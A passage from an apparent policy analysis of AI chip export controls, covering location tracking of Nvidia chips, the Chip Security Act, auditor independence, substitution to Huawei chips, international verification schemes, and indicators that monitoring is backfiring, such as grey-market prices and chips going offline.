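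An independent body might also make foreign buyers less suspicious, though perhaps not by much, since under CSET's plan the Bureau would certify it. A Malaysian minister who distrusts Washington may see little difference between an American agency and a contractor that the agency approves. An auditor chosen jointly with the host country would be more convincing, but harder for Washington to control. Auditors paid by the companies they inspect also have a reason to be lenient, as financial auditors do. No accreditation system for chip auditors exists yet, so these arguments are untested.

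### Covering the substitutes

American precursor laws repeatedly left one source uncovered, and AI monitoring should avoid the same mistake. Examples would be tracking Nvidia's chips but not AMD's, or checking customers at large cloud companies but not small ones. The Chip Security Act would cover both chip makers. Older chips could be covered too. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contain the encryption key needed for location checks.

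Gomes proposes a different way to deal with unmonitored substitutes, which is to subsidize monitored cloud computing. Gomes argues that restriction without a supervised alternative pushes people to informal channels and offshore providers, while subsidized access would keep more of them in view. There is a need for such access, since only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer GPUs. The evidence is weaker than the argument, because it comes mostly from chip smuggling and from employees using chatbots that their companies had banned, which are responses to being denied access rather than to monitoring. Subsidies would also cost money and, as Gomes accepts, would do nothing about the people who most want to avoid being seen.

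Developers could still switch to Huawei's chips, in which Washington can't put trackers, or to open-weight models, which no government can recall after people have copied them. Barnett estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so small groups and old chips will matter more over time. Monitoring more small users in response would cost more and push more of them toward unmonitored alternatives.

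### Agreement between governments

If Malaysia, the Gulf states and other hosts of large data centres applied similar checks to every maker's chips, a buyer that switched to Huawei would remain visible, which would raise q2 in the formula. If q2 rose from 0.3 to 0.5 for foreign buyers, monitoring could not backfire even if 90 per cent of the work continued after the move. At most 45 per cent of the activity could then go unseen, compared with 60 per cent before the rule.

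Governments could also check one another. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme in which countries install narrow-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and build a shared data centre that both sides have verified. The shared centre would run the necessary calculations without exposing private data. Avellar adds that governments could use checks developed for export controls to test methods that a later agreement might need.

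The obstacles are mainly political. China has the most to gain from selling untracked chips, so it has little reason to join an American scheme. Barnett warns that states may refuse to include chips at military sites and some may stockpile chips before an agreement takes effect. Stockpiling would be a form of backfire, because the prospect of monitoring would lead governments to hide chips they would otherwise have kept in the open. Long public negotiations with no interim reporting would give them the most time to do this.

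### Signs of backfire

Rivals' export sales are the most obvious sign to watch and the easiest to misread. If Malaysia chose Huawei, it would be the first foreign government known to have picked Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. In early September, the government had not announced a supplier and the number of chips was unclear (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*). In a June interview, a Huawei executive said the company was considering offering its AI chips in Latin America too (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

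Huawei's chip sales outside China could grow because its chips had improved or because American licences took too long. It would be better evidence that tracking drives buyers away if a buyer could get American chips quickly, with tracking as the only new condition, and still chose Huawei. Sales inside China are almost no use as evidence of this, because the American and Chinese governments both limit what buyers there can choose.

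Grey-market prices also need careful interpretation. Smuggled chips cost more in China mainly because of the export ban. If tracking made smuggling harder, that premium should rise, and the rise would be a sign of success. A better test would compare the prices of used chips with and without working location checks in a country where both are legal, such as Malaysia. If buyers there paid 10 per cent more for untracked chips of the same age and model, the difference would directly measure how much they valued avoiding the check. Nobody seems to have collected such prices yet.

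A capable model whose hardware nobody can account for would be more alarming. Analysts can estimate how much computing a model probably took and compare it with the chips its developer is known to have. But Barnett's range for how quickly methods improve is too wide to make this comparison reliable. A model that would have needed 10,000 chips last year might need anywhere from fewer than 200 to about 3,300 this year. A surprising model is a reason to look for hidden chips, but only physical or financial evidence could show that they exist.

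Another sign would be the number of chips that stop replying to location checks. Burga points out that an owner can easily take a chip offline, but that its silence would draw attention. Chips can also go offline for innocent reasons, so officials need to know how often this normally happens before they can recognise an unusual rate. Cloud companies could also count the customers who abandon an application when asked for identification and, where possible, find out where they went.

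All these comparisons need figures from before the rules take effect. CNAS recommended in 2025 that exporters notify the Bureau of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. Neither Nvidia's tracking requirement nor the Chip Security Act is in force yet, so officials still have some time to collect those figures.
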